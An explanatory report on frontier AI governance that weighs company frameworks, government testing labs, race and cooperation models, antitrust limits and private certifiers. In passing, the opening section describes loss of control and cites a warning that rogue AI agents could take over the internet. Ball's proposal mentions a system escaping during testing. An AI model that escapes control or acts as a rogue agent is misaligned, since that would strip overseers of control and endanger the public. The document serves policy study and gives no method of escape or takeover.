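# Will companies or government laboratories set the safety norms for frontier AI?

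## What it means to set a safety norm first

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability that any developer has reached. It is a kind of general-purpose AI, which is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from writing computer code to answering chemistry questions. Developers produce these abilities by running a process that adjusts the strengths of billions of connections inside the model until its outputs improve, rather than by writing them in by hand, and they cannot always predict what the finished model will be able to do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Training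 costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027.

Few organisations can afford this, and in late 2026 the leading ones are companies. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI arm of SpaceX (formerly xAI) as the four biggest. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) gives a figure of roughly five. People in the industry call these companies "labs", but a state laboratory is a research body that a government owns, or mainly funds and directs.

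Severe misuse and loss of control are the harms that make these models a matter for governments. Misuse means a person uses a model to do something like make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Loss of control means an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Opinions on this risk differ widely and are changing. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default outcome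 if anyone soon builds AI far beyond human ability.

Nobody can yet give a numerical guarantee that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Releasing a model therefore means accepting some risk, as does continuing to train it, and much of that risk falls on people who have no dealings with the company. Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk in effect decides whether the model is released.

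### Four terms and one invented model

A risk tolerance is the level of risk, in likelihood and severity of harm, that a decision-maker is prepared to accept. Older industries state theirs in numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

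AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that should trigger stronger safeguards once reached. The thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which companies publish how they assess and limit severe risks. They usually form half of an if-then commitment that named safeguards will be in place if a model reaches the threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It uses ability as a proxy for risk and includes no probability or number of deaths.

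Legislators have used a cruder proxy, the amount of training computation. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a former US executive order required reports from 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can now also improve results by using more computation when the model runs, which a training threshold does not count.

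A safety norm is a shared expectation about how developers of powerful AI should behave, whether or not a law requires it. A legal rule is a requirement that a state can enforce.

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron, and Heron passes a test of practical virology at the level of a trained specialist. The company's framework names that score as a capability threshold, so Heron has reached it. To illustrate the danger with made-up figures, suppose a thousand people a year want to release a pathogen, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding without help. The yearly chance of an attack is then about one in 1,000. With Heron's help, each person's chance rises tenfold, and the yearly chance becomes one in 100. If the company then adds filters that keep nine in ten of these people from getting the help, the yearly chance drops to about one in 500.

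Whether one in 500 is acceptable, given what Heron might do for medicine, is a question of risk tolerance, and a virology score can't be used to answer it. Two companies with the same test and threshold could reach different answers. They could also choose different baselines. The risk has nearly doubled compared with a world without Heron, but Heron may seem to add nothing if a rival already sells an equally able model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies already choose their baselines inconsistently, and that the total risk can rise gradually while each new model passes its own comparison.

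A safety norm exists when other developers, customers and researchers all expect a company to add filters to a model before releasing it. A statute that punishes release without filters creates a legal rule, and the norm and the rule can each exist without the other.

Real models are harder to judge than Heron. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It supported a long trial in a physical laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Even a threshold that looks automatic on paper requires somebody to judge whether a model has crossed it.

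### Building, applying and testing

A government laboratory could be a builder of frontier systems, a user of systems that others built, or a tester. These roles would give it very different amounts of power over a safety norm.

A government laboratory that built its own frontier model would face every decision that a company faces, including whether to stop. No state directs the building of frontier models today, and supporters and critics of the idea disagree about how it would affect safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper in which economists find that a government-sponsored project designed for safety rather than speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful. Barnett and Scher consider a US national project that races other countries. They expect it to lower the risk of misuse, because one central body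 could impose safeguards and keep the technology from spreading, but they rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high, the same as for lightly regulated companies.

A laboratory that uses a company's model in its own physics research, for instance, gets a finished product, so it has only a customer's influence. That influence can still matter. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law, proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation.

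Testing laboratories such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute examine models that belong to someone else. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had the staff and equipment. It could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that this requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. A tester in this position supplies evidence and leaves the decision about risk to the developer.

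### The chicken-and-egg problem

A government that wants to write a good limit for models like Heron needs to know what such models can do and which safeguards hold. The developers have that knowledge. They know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how the model scored on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, partly for sound commercial reasons. They also have unreleased systems that are more capable than anything an outsider can examine. The cost would make it hard for a government to repeat the work, and the government may lack people who could interpret the results. OpenAI itself advises the US government to build up CAISI's expertise before giving it large new duties, which would also delay those duties.

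This problem is made worse by timing, because AI abilities change from month to month and a major law takes years. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in a measure that does not work, but waiting for proof leaves the public exposed. A cautious government will tend to wait until companies have built the systems and discovered what makes them safer.

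For a company, safeguards cost money and extra months of testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while most victims of an attack are not its customers. Companies fear a race to the bottom, though competition can in principle also produce a race to the top, in which rivals copy or exceed each other's safeguards. Anthropic argues that the total risk to the world depends on every developer. In its view, if one careful developer pauses while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

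Anthropic promises less than it used to. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy has also added competitor clauses, which make a company's own safeguards depend on what its rivals do. For firmer commitments, Anthropic looks to bodies that could govern all the relevant developers, which ultimately means governments, but governments are waiting for the companies.

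On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of development, and within nine hours Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he saw AI as a contest with China. Congress stayed divided and inactive. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Two months later Amodei asked for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training or release, arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". By then, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, eleven weeks had passed without a new law.

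David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks the companies' plea is a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules whose fixed costs large firms can absorb and small ones cannot. In September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. His challenge has some merit, because companies can limit themselves without others doing the same when the burden is moderate. Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 and found the burden reasonable. VandeHei and Allen reported that it has also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and the others keep going, has not yet arisen.

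The case for government is stronger for expensive safeguards. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, concluded that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies, so even a willing company can't provide that protection alone.

Governments also depend on developers only in part. They hold classified intelligence and expertise in weapons defence that no company can match. Estimating Heron's danger requires knowing how many people want a pathogen and how close they are to getting one, and an intelligence service is better placed to find that out than Heron's makers. A government could state now how much risk is too much without understanding how a model works, but it needs the developer's evidence to check whether a particular model exceeds that limit.

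Even a government that bound its own companies would face the same difficulty abroad. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slowed more, he thinks, rivals outside the reach of American law would pull ahead.

### Writing, applying and making others follow

Setting a safety norm first involves three acts, which different institutions may perform: writing the limit, applying it to a real decision, and making others follow it. A government or a company can therefore do one of these while lacking the means to do another.

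Writing a limit means stating it in words or numbers. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, have largely written their own thresholds. Writing a limit is the easiest part of setting a norm, and Anthropic now publishes industry-wide limits that it does not promise to keep if others ignore them.

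Applying a limit means comparing an actual model with it and then releasing, delaying or stopping. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies with similar thresholds apply them differently. Some halt when a model reaches a threshold, while others add safeguards, and they often leave no margin for test errors. At Heron, staff apply the limit when they look at an unclear result and decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's choice before release.

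The remaining act is to get developers who did not write the limit to follow it. A legislature can do this by statute, a large buyer through its terms of purchase, and an agency through release control, which is a government's formal or informal power to delay, limit or reverse the release of a model. Rivals may also follow the limit without being forced to, because customers or staff come to expect it.

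Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government would have a large part in writing and enforcing the limits, but developers would apply them. Congress would write the duties and CAISI would test the models, while the developer would still decide on release and face penalties for breaking its transparency, reporting and safety obligations. The reverse is also possible, with a company writing a threshold and an official using it to hold back a model.

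In Heron's case, suppose the company publishes its threshold in March and releases the model with filters in June, and a legislature makes such filters compulsory two years later. The company wrote the limit and applied it first, and the state made others follow. If a state laboratory had designed the virology test, it would have helped write the limit. If a rival had meanwhile sold an equally able model without filters, and neither customers nor other developers had minded, the filters would have been one company's habit rather than a safety norm until the statute passed.

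## The case that competition between companies produces safety norms

Some people expect competition to spread safeguards such as Heron's filters without a statute. Leung (2019) made an early version of this argument in a 2018 talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*. Leung argued that states are ill-equipped to lead while the rules for AI are still taking shape, that private laboratories are better placed to do so, and that those laboratories can have commercial reasons to lead in a way that serves the public.

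Leung did not think companies could govern AI alone. They cannot pass laws, and outside groups are often better at checking whether companies keep their promises. The hope was that companies would demonstrate workable rules and that others would follow them. That requires companies to know more and move faster than states, to profit from a reputation for safety, and to copy each other's good practices.

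### Knowledge and speed

Leung argues that governments write laws as if a technology were fixed, when it keeps changing. Governments also have few people who can judge where AI is heading, so they either clamp down out of fear or do too little too late. Companies see new results as they come in, and they already work across borders, which the risks also cross. Leung's best precedent is from biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order began screening their customers for malicious purposes on their own initiative. The practice became US policy a couple of years later.

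Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, adds in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that governments are slow partly by design. A state can seize property and imprison people, so citizens want its rules to be predictable and hard to change. A private body without those powers can safely correct a bad rule more quickly. Ball thinks this speed matters because nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of an AI system, and the first rules will probably be wrong. He admits that private governance requires the public to trust the AI field a great deal, and wants transparency rules and government oversight in return.

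The argument from knowledge covers only half of what a safety norm contains. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, distinguish governments' technical deficit from companies' democratic deficit. Heron's makers know better than anyone how often its filters fail, but that gives them no special standing to decide that a one-in-500 yearly chance of an attack is acceptable to people who never bought the product. Companies may also misjudge their own systems. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that an overconfident developer will spend too little on precautions even if it means well.

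Events since 2018 support Leung's point about speed, since Congress has yet to pass the law the companies requested. The point about expertise has held up less well, because CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute now give governments some technical staff of their own. The point about scale has also held up poorly. A company that sells in many countries still has no authority over its competitors, which is why Amodei eventually asked for legal compulsion.

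### Rewards for a safe reputation

Askell and colleagues explain that companies in most industries invest in safety because customers pay less for dangerous products, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Employees also put pressure on companies. In 2018 Leung cited Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which had all responded to protests from staff and the public over their uses of AI.

Each of these rewards depends on conditions that AI meets poorly. Customers can pay more for a safer model only if they can tell which one is safer, and even experts struggle to explain what a neural network will do. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a bad way to find out when an accident might kill thousands of people. Sales also would not reflect harm to people who are not customers.

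Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a model carries a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Society should be willing to spend up to $1 billion a year to remove that risk. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so removing the risk is worth only $100 million a year to its owners.

Pressure from staff affects some companies more than others. Google's engineers published an open letter against selling AI to the government, and Google then said it wouldn't, while Microsoft said it would. When asked about this after the talk, Leung replied that some companies plausibly care a lot about such questions, while others don't and can get away with not caring.

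Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market pressure together have made failures expensive for them. If so, industries that are both competitive and safe are poor evidence that competition would produce safety without the law.

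### Restraint that keeps a law away

A company may also restrain itself to avoid legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out the economics of this idea in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), and Lyon explained it for general readers in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003). Politics is expensive for everyone who takes part, so if an industry voluntarily fixes the most urgent part of a problem, campaigners may decide that the rest isn't worth a fight. The industry then avoids that expense and can choose its own methods.

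As a made-up example, suppose a strict law on AI filters would be worth 30 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 10 and be certain to succeed. The public would campaign and gain 20. Now suppose the companies voluntarily add filters worth 21. The law would add only 9 more, less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. The companies avoid the strictest filters, and the public gains 21 instead of 20. This is why Lyon and his co-authors thought the public was unlikely to lose from such bargains. If the voluntary measures disappoint, campaigners still have the resources they saved.

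The bargain fails if the threat of a law isn't credible. If the campaign has only an even chance of success, its expected benefit halves, and voluntary filters worth just over 10 are enough to prevent it. If the chance falls to one in three, the expected benefit of the law is 10, the same as the cost of the campaign, so the companies can do nothing and still face no campaign.

This reasoning assumes that campaigners judge the voluntary measures correctly. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials react to such measures. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The experiments concerned pollution, but they give some support to Hadfield and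 Freedman's worry that self-regulation can look like accountability without providing much of it. One aim of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, was to head off government intervention.

Governments can weaken their own threat to regulate. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed taxes on energy, met fierce resistance and gave up by June. It then offered subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon argues that when an industry expects a gentle programme to follow the defeat of a law, it has more reason to fight the law and less reason to regulate itself. American AI companies have been in a similar position since the White House accord, with Congress inactive, so the wish to forestall a federal law can't be restraining them much at the moment. Some of them are asking for such a law, which needs a different explanation.

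### Whether rivals copy good practice

Private bodies have a good record of setting standards where everyone gains by doing the same thing. American railways agreed among themselves on time zones, track gauges and signals, as Hadfield and Freedman recount. A railway that kept its own gauge would have cut itself off from the network. But a developer that leaves out Heron's filters after everyone else has added them suffers no comparable loss, and it may win customers who find the filters annoying.

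Even profitable safeguards can fail to spread. Lyon tells how the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical at a plant in Michigan. Toxic emissions fell by 37 percent and Dow saved $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other companies to try something similar, and none accepted.

DuPont's withdrawal from chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, spread through an international treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required production to fall by half by 1999. In 1988, after new evidence of damage, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999, and in 1990 governments amended the treaty to require a full phase-out by 2000. Many people credited DuPont with making the tighter limit possible. Governments could see from its promise that the change was affordable, and the promise was more believable than lobbying because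 DuPont would bear the cost itself.

DuPont also led in the substitutes, so it stood to gain the most from the new limit. Lyon thinks the benefit to the ozone layer probably outweighed any loss of competition, but warns that this may not be true of other products. The case offers one explanation for why some AI companies ask for regulation. A developer that already runs strong safeguards has shown that they are affordable, and a law would impose the cost on rivals that lack them. So David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture and the companies' claim to be acting for safety can both be true.

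### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams competing to be the first to create a very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

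A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the losing team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, *e* the enmity and *s* the safety level the leader chooses. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, or in other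 words as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its place, so it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

Suppose Heron's makers are ahead of a single rival and the enmity between them is 0.5. With a wide lead of 0.4, they choose a safety level of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. With a narrow lead of 0.05, the same people with the same values choose 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. The table also covers a more hostile race and a friendlier one.

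| Chance of disaster | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide lead (0.4) | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Narrow lead (0.05) | 95% | 90% | 50% |

A close race between friendly teams is slightly safer here than a lopsided race between very hostile ones. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured real leads or hostility on this scale.

The result counts against Leung's argument that companies will behave well because they need a functioning world to do business in. Every team in the race model regards a disaster as the worst outcome, but each still cuts its precautions because it would rather run some risk than let a rival win.

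Extra teams raise the chance of disaster because they shrink the expected capability gap between the top two. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the chance is 83 percent with two teams and 92 percent with five. Knowing one another's capabilities can also raise the chance. With two teams, it falls to 75 percent if neither knows any team's capability, including its own.

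The formula stays the same if the two teams are states with their own national laboratories, because it depends on the lead and the enmity, not on who owns the laboratory. A government that took over Heron would choose the same safety level if the lead and enmity were unchanged. Public ownership would help if it widened the lead or reduced the enmity, for example by merging domestic rivals. It would hurt if states feared each other more than companies do, which is possible because a defeated state may fear for its security, while a defeated company can buy the winner's product. At a lead of 0.4, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 triples the chance of disaster, from 20 to 60 percent. Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead rests on similar reasoning.

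The race model leaves out most of what the optimists rely on. It has no customers, courts or regulators, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down. If buyers preferred the safer system strongly enough, precautions would raise a team's score and teams would compete to be safer. The model also assumes that the race has a finishing line. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead continue indefinitely, and that companies which enter a market late often do better than those which enter first. Companies have less reason to skip precautions when being first is worth little.

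### When rivals cooperate

Askell and colleagues ask when a company would develop its systems responsibly in the expectation that its rival will do the same. They call this cooperation, and the companies can go on competing in everything else. Let *p* be the chance, in the company's estimation, that the rival will cooperate. The company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it alone does, *c* if it alone cuts corners and *d* if both do. It should cooperate if

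*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Five changes make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger gain from mutual care (a higher *a*), a smaller loss from being the only careful one (a higher *b*), a smaller reward for cheating (a lower *c*), and a worse outcome if everyone cheats (a lower *d*).

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 12 and *d* is 4. The company then does better by cutting corners, however much it trusts its rival. If customers leave a company that cheats, and *c* falls to 8, cooperation pays as long as *p* is above two-thirds. If the careful company also loses less when its rival cheats, so that *b* rises to 2, *p* only has to be above one-half. For close competitors, *c* rises instead, because a small gain in speed can put either of them ahead.

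A competitor clause like Anthropic's fits this scheme. It raises *b* because the company can relax its safeguards if its rivals relax theirs, but it may also make the rivals less confident that the safeguards will last.

Companies trust each other more when they can see each other's precautions. This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. In the race model, the danger comes from teams knowing how capable each team is, while Askell and colleagues want companies to reveal their intentions and conduct. A developer could publish its safeguards and have outsiders check them without disclosing how far along its next model is. In practice, it is hard to disclose safeguards without also disclosing capabilities, because a safety framework tied to capability thresholds reveals roughly what a model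 can do.

Repeated interaction also helps, because companies that expect to deal with each other for years can reward good conduct and punish bad conduct. Askell and colleagues caution that very rapid progress would make competition more like a single round, in which a company that cheats may never face retaliation.

### Safety agreements and antitrust law

Rivals could agree to be careful, but American law restricts agreements between competitors. The public gains when companies undercut one another's prices, even though the companies suffer, so antitrust law is meant to stop them from agreeing not to compete. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains how this affects AI. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Under the per se rule, courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict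 output without considering whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A pause in development restricts output, so its legal risk depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead assesses four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Arrangement | What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
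|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to stop when any member's model fails | Considerable, and the per se rule probably applies |
| Shared auditor | Each promises the same outside auditor to stop when told | Uncertain, with an argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | They stop because a law tells them to | None |

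The safest arrangements are a pause without any mutual promise, which doesn't change the race between companies, and a legal requirement, which the state must impose. The commitments that would most increase trust between companies are the riskiest.

Cooperation short of a pause is already under way. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon and has an agreement to share safety information. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with its two main competitors on safety measures. Within a week, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*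 (2026), a lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, to the possible harm of paying subscribers. Felstead says the key question in such a case is whether the companies made an agreement, and endorsing the same essay does not necessarily amount to one.

Opinions differ on whether antitrust law needs to change. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, regard the companies' request for an exemption as a ruse and think safety talks can go ahead without one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows more coordination than the companies' requests suggest. The question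 was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the release of new abilities needs special protection.

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recalls that companies once hesitated to warn each other about cyberattacks because their lawyers had told them it might break antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that such sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, reasoning that technical details of an attack differ from prices, output or business plans. A similar statement could cover sharing newly discovered ways to bypass a model's filters. The same reasoning would not easily extend to an agreement to slow releases, since their speed is a matter of output and business plans. Such a statement also would not bind private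 plaintiffs, who bring most American antitrust cases.

### Licensed private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a way to reward careful companies without an agreement between them. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private certifiers, which would have to show technical competence and independence from the industry. The certifiers would write safety and security standards. Any developer could choose a certifier, submit to a yearly audit and, if it passed, gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would not cover harm from a company's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a system that escapes during testing.

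Ball offers this protection because he thinks lawsuits are a bad way to govern misuse. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and general intelligence has even more uses than a telephone. Without a statute, judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first standards, in whatever order accidents occurred. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if it was not the most to blame. But the protection would also remove some of the pressure that liability puts on developers. Ball suggests possible compromises, such as limiting the protection when damage passes $500 million, or presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care and letting victims try to disprove it in court.

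Ball proposes collective punishment to keep developers from choosing the most lenient certifier and certifiers from relaxing their standards to attract them. If a careless certifier approves a company whose model then causes major harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and all the certifier's other clients lose their protection too. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with lax standards or reckless clients.

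This works only if companies believe the commission would revoke a certifier's licence. With so few leading developers, a popular certifier might cover most of the industry. Revoking its licence would expose every developer it covers to lawsuits at once, so the commission might well hesitate. Ball calls the measure blunt and intends it for serious misconduct, so the commission's periodic reviews would have to catch small reductions in rigour, which would require inspectors who understand the technology well enough to notice them. Ball expects the certifiers to recruit from the AI companies, and suggests rules on shareholdings and board seats to limit the conflict of interest.

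Hadfield and Freedman support a similar scheme, and Ball drew heavily on earlier work by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government defines the outcomes that developers must achieve, on biological risk for example, and licensed private organisations compete to verify them. A bill in Ohio would give developers that submit to verification a presumption of reasonable care. Ball would leave most of the decision about how much risk is acceptable to the certifiers' standards, whereas Hadfield and Freedman would have the government make that decision before any certifier began work.

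## What companies have promised and whether it held

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, partly to start a race to the top. It hoped that rivals would publish similar policies, and that these would become voluntary industry standards or be written into law. The best available test of the argument that competition produces safety norms is what the rivals later promised, and what all of the companies did when their promises became hard to keep.

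### How the frameworks spread

The rivals did follow with their own frameworks. OpenAI's first came three months later, on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish similar frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

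Some of the copying is visible in the companies' documents. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI notes that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons are also similar. Anthropic's covers help for people with basic technical training, and OpenAI's covers help for novices with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic also says that some companies have installed biological weapons filters similar to its own.

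Competition doesn't fully explain why companies published safety policies, because governments were also pressing them to. The British government asked leading developers to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and two governments hosted the Seoul summit where companies made their commitments. Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's but only days before the Seoul summit, so the footnotes are better evidence of imitation than the dates. Newer frameworks are even weaker evidence, because California's SB 53 and other laws now require large developers to publish one.

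*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how competition for recruits pushes companies to imitate each other's responsible practices. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is testimony from the chief executive of the company that gains most from the story, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

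Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this practice but sees two problems. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think the company wants to hear about, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about. The second problem is more serious. Amodei concedes that a company influences its rivals more when it is ahead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Anthropic therefore speeds up the race for capability while drawing other companies towards better safeguards. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safeguards badly inadequate, and on that view this is a bad trade. Someone who thought those safeguards nearly sufficient could reasonably conclude the opposite.

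### Scores for the documents and for conduct

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria it drew from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

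The researchers also calculated that a company would score 52 percent if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. A race to the top among these 12 companies would therefore have stopped at about half marks until someone developed a new practice. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical risk tolerance or named a level of capability at which they would stop development. Low scores partly reflect SaferAI's decision to judge AI companies against methods that nuclear operators have had decades to develop and AI companies lack. The researchers also graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document.

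In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight promises from leading AI companies, on matters such as outside testing, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed through 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, the lowest score was 13 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

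The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may protect their weights better than their scores indicate, because the researchers could credit only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons to keep their security private. The companies also had different amounts of time to act on their promises, since seven signed in July 2023, eight in September and Apple a year later. Even so, a 70-point gap between companies that made the same promises is hard to explain if they were under strong pressure to match the leader. The scores reflect past practice, and most of the companies have since changed their policies.

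### Small breaches and early revisions

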